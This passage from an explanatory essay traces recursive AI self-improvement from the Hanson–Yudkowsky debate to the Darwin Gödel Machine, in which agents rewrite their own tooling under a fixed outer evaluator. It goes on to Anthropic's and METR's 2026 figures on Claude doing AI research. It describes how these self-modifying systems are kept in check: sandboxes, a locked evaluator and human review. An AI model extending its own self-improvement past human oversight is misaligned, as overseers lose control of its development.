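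Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. He was wrong about programming, which became one of AI's strongest skills.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world, and Hanson still doubted it. Yudkowsky described progress in terms of cascades, cycles and insights. In a cascade, one development leads to another. A cycle is a cascade that repeats and feeds itself, and an insight suddenly makes a searcher much better at finding solutions. These terms made his position clearer, but neither man had a self-improving program to measure.

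In his 2015 survey, Yampolskiy distinguished between direct and indirect self-improvement, which later proved useful. A system improves itself directly when it makes all the changes itself, and indirectly when it works with others, such as human scientists. He thought people who used better software to build better AI were already doing a limited version of the indirect kind, though he hesitated to call it self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same.

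### From source code to weights

The AI systems that now come closest to general intelligence descend from neural networks, not from Webmind's nodes or Yudkowsky's five levels. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the next decade networks replaced hand-built systems in speech recognition, translation and many other fields. They improved with more examples and faster chips, while hand-built systems improved mainly when somebody wrote something new for them.

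The large language models of the 2020s learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

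Heavily simplified, pretraining is a short loop:

```
for text in training_texts:
    guess = predict_next_word(text, weights)
    weights = adjust(weights, guess, text)
```

The model's knowledge of French grammar and sorting algorithms is in its weights, not in these lines. Weights are numbers that set the strengths of the connections in the network, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Yudkowsky's codic modality would have perceived only the loop, so it would have missed the knowledge in the weights.

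An AI of this kind could change the ordinary software around the model, such as its tools for editing files. It could also change the code and data used to train the next model. Rewriting the weights directly, as a programmer rewrites source code, would be closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but nobody understands a whole large model well enough to do that.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI let an AI rewrite the software around its model. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that modifies itself but replaced the proofs with tests.

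Their system works on coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read, edit and run files. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. Each of the 80 rounds then had four steps:

1. A fixed outer program chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
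2. The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A new agent can therefore stay in the archive even if it does worse than its parent. This mattered because the best agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. Evolution has difficulty with changes that help only in combination, and the archive partly makes up for this.

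The agents took tests from two collections. SWE-bench contains real bug reports from software projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, a sample of the tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
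| SWE-bench, after replacing the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, after replacing the model with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The fall from 38.0 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot is expected, because a search that picks its winner on a small set of tasks selects partly for luck. The 50.0 percent on SWE-bench may be somewhat too high for the same reason. But the new agents also did better with other models and on unseen tests, so most of the gains were real.

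The improvements were ordinary good engineering. The best agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon shrank. This is some evidence that the rewritten agents were better at rewriting agents, the kind of feedback Yudkowsky and Good had imagined. Eurisko never achieved this, but it had no understanding of code. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a model that had already learned to program.

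However, the improvement had limits. The agents could not change the outer program that chose and tested them, just as Eurisko could not alter the small layer that Lenat protected. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The fixed model also limited how good the agents could become, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining it to future work. They ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change.

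Better models have brought larger gains than better tools, so an AI that rewrites only its tools leaves its most valuable part, the model, unchanged. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, models went in two years from solving a few percent of SWE-bench to solving nearly all of its solvable problems.

Later systems loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers several more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants can count as a success. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. All of these systems still mainly modify the software around a model.

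### How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was over 90 percent in September, according to an amended securities filing described in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Each engineer contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter.

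These numbers overstate the gain in research, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 60 percent of a researcher's time. If coding becomes 8 times faster, the same work takes 47.5 percent of the old time, so the researcher is about 2.1 times as productive. If it becomes 45 times faster, the figure rises only to about 2.4, and it can never exceed 2.5. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, calculated what the eightfold increase implied under several standard economic models, assuming that code quality had not changed (Kwa 2026). Every economic model gave more than a twofold gain in a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

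Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, including coding, in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explained that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that it did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

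Anthropic's tests show which parts of research Claude does well. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warned that the 52-fold result doesn't mean real training sped up by that much, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was.

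In a less structured test, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

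Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic concluded that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

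### An outside check

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI assistance was speeding up progress. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, the pace without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

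METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central point. METR's estimate is still better evidence than Anthropic's own figures, because its investigators were independent of the company and saw data that no other outsider had.

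According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, most of the speedup came from AI helping human researchers. AI working alone could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and noted that METR had seen no clear bottleneck. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. Hanson questioned this kind of assumption in 1998, because the easy improvements usually come first. One bottleneck has already appeared at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But the company has started using Claude for review too, so this sort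 of bottleneck may not last.

### Current practice on the scale of 2002

In 2002, Yudkowsky described epochs in which a seed AI would gradually take over its own development. These epochs fit current practice fairly well if a model that helps develop the next model counts as improving itself, although deciding which epoch a system is in takes some judgment.

| Sequence | Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude at Anthropic, 2026 |
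|---|---|---|
| Understanding code | Third epoch for its tools, since it invents features and tests them | Third epoch, since it invents and tests ways to train models |
| Improving itself | Between the second and third, since it sees many improvements but needs weeks of computing | Third epoch, since people still set most of the new directions |
| Sharing the work with people | Makes every change to the agent but none to the model | Late third epoch, since it does much of the work but depends on people's judgment |

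Claude isn't close to the fourth epoch of understanding, which requires an AI to trace its intelligence down to its own code and data. It can read the program that trains a model, but it can't read its own weights and work out why it reasons as it does. It learns that a new training method is better by testing it on another model.

This evidence supports Yudkowsky's claims that an AI could do a large share of the work on its successors before it matched people in every way, and that its abilities would be uneven. It doesn't support his belief that the AI would need to understand its own design first. Claude improves the next model much as human researchers do, by proposing changes and running experiments. It learned much of what it knows about programming from code people had written, whereas Yudkowsky had expected to build a special sense for code.

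The process is also less self-contained than a seed AI's. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time in August 2026, alongside the company's employees. This is closer to Hall's community of researchers, and to what Yampolskiy called indirect self-improvement, than to one program rewriting itself. Every experiment also requires expensive computing, as Szabo had expected. A doubled pace falls short of the hard takeoff in the seed AI plan.

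Nobody yet knows whether the gains will compound, which in the terms of the 1998 debate means that each improvement in a model leads to an improvement at least as large in the next one. METR's estimate compares one recent period with an earlier one, so it can't show how much of each gain carries over. Finding out would take similar measurements over several generations of models.

Some researchers want to slow the process before then. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits on their models' abilities and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent of 2001, except that the companies, rather than the AI, would do the pausing. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan agreed that companies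 "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but pointed out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. That stage could therefore make a model much better at AI research without bringing it closer to the limit.
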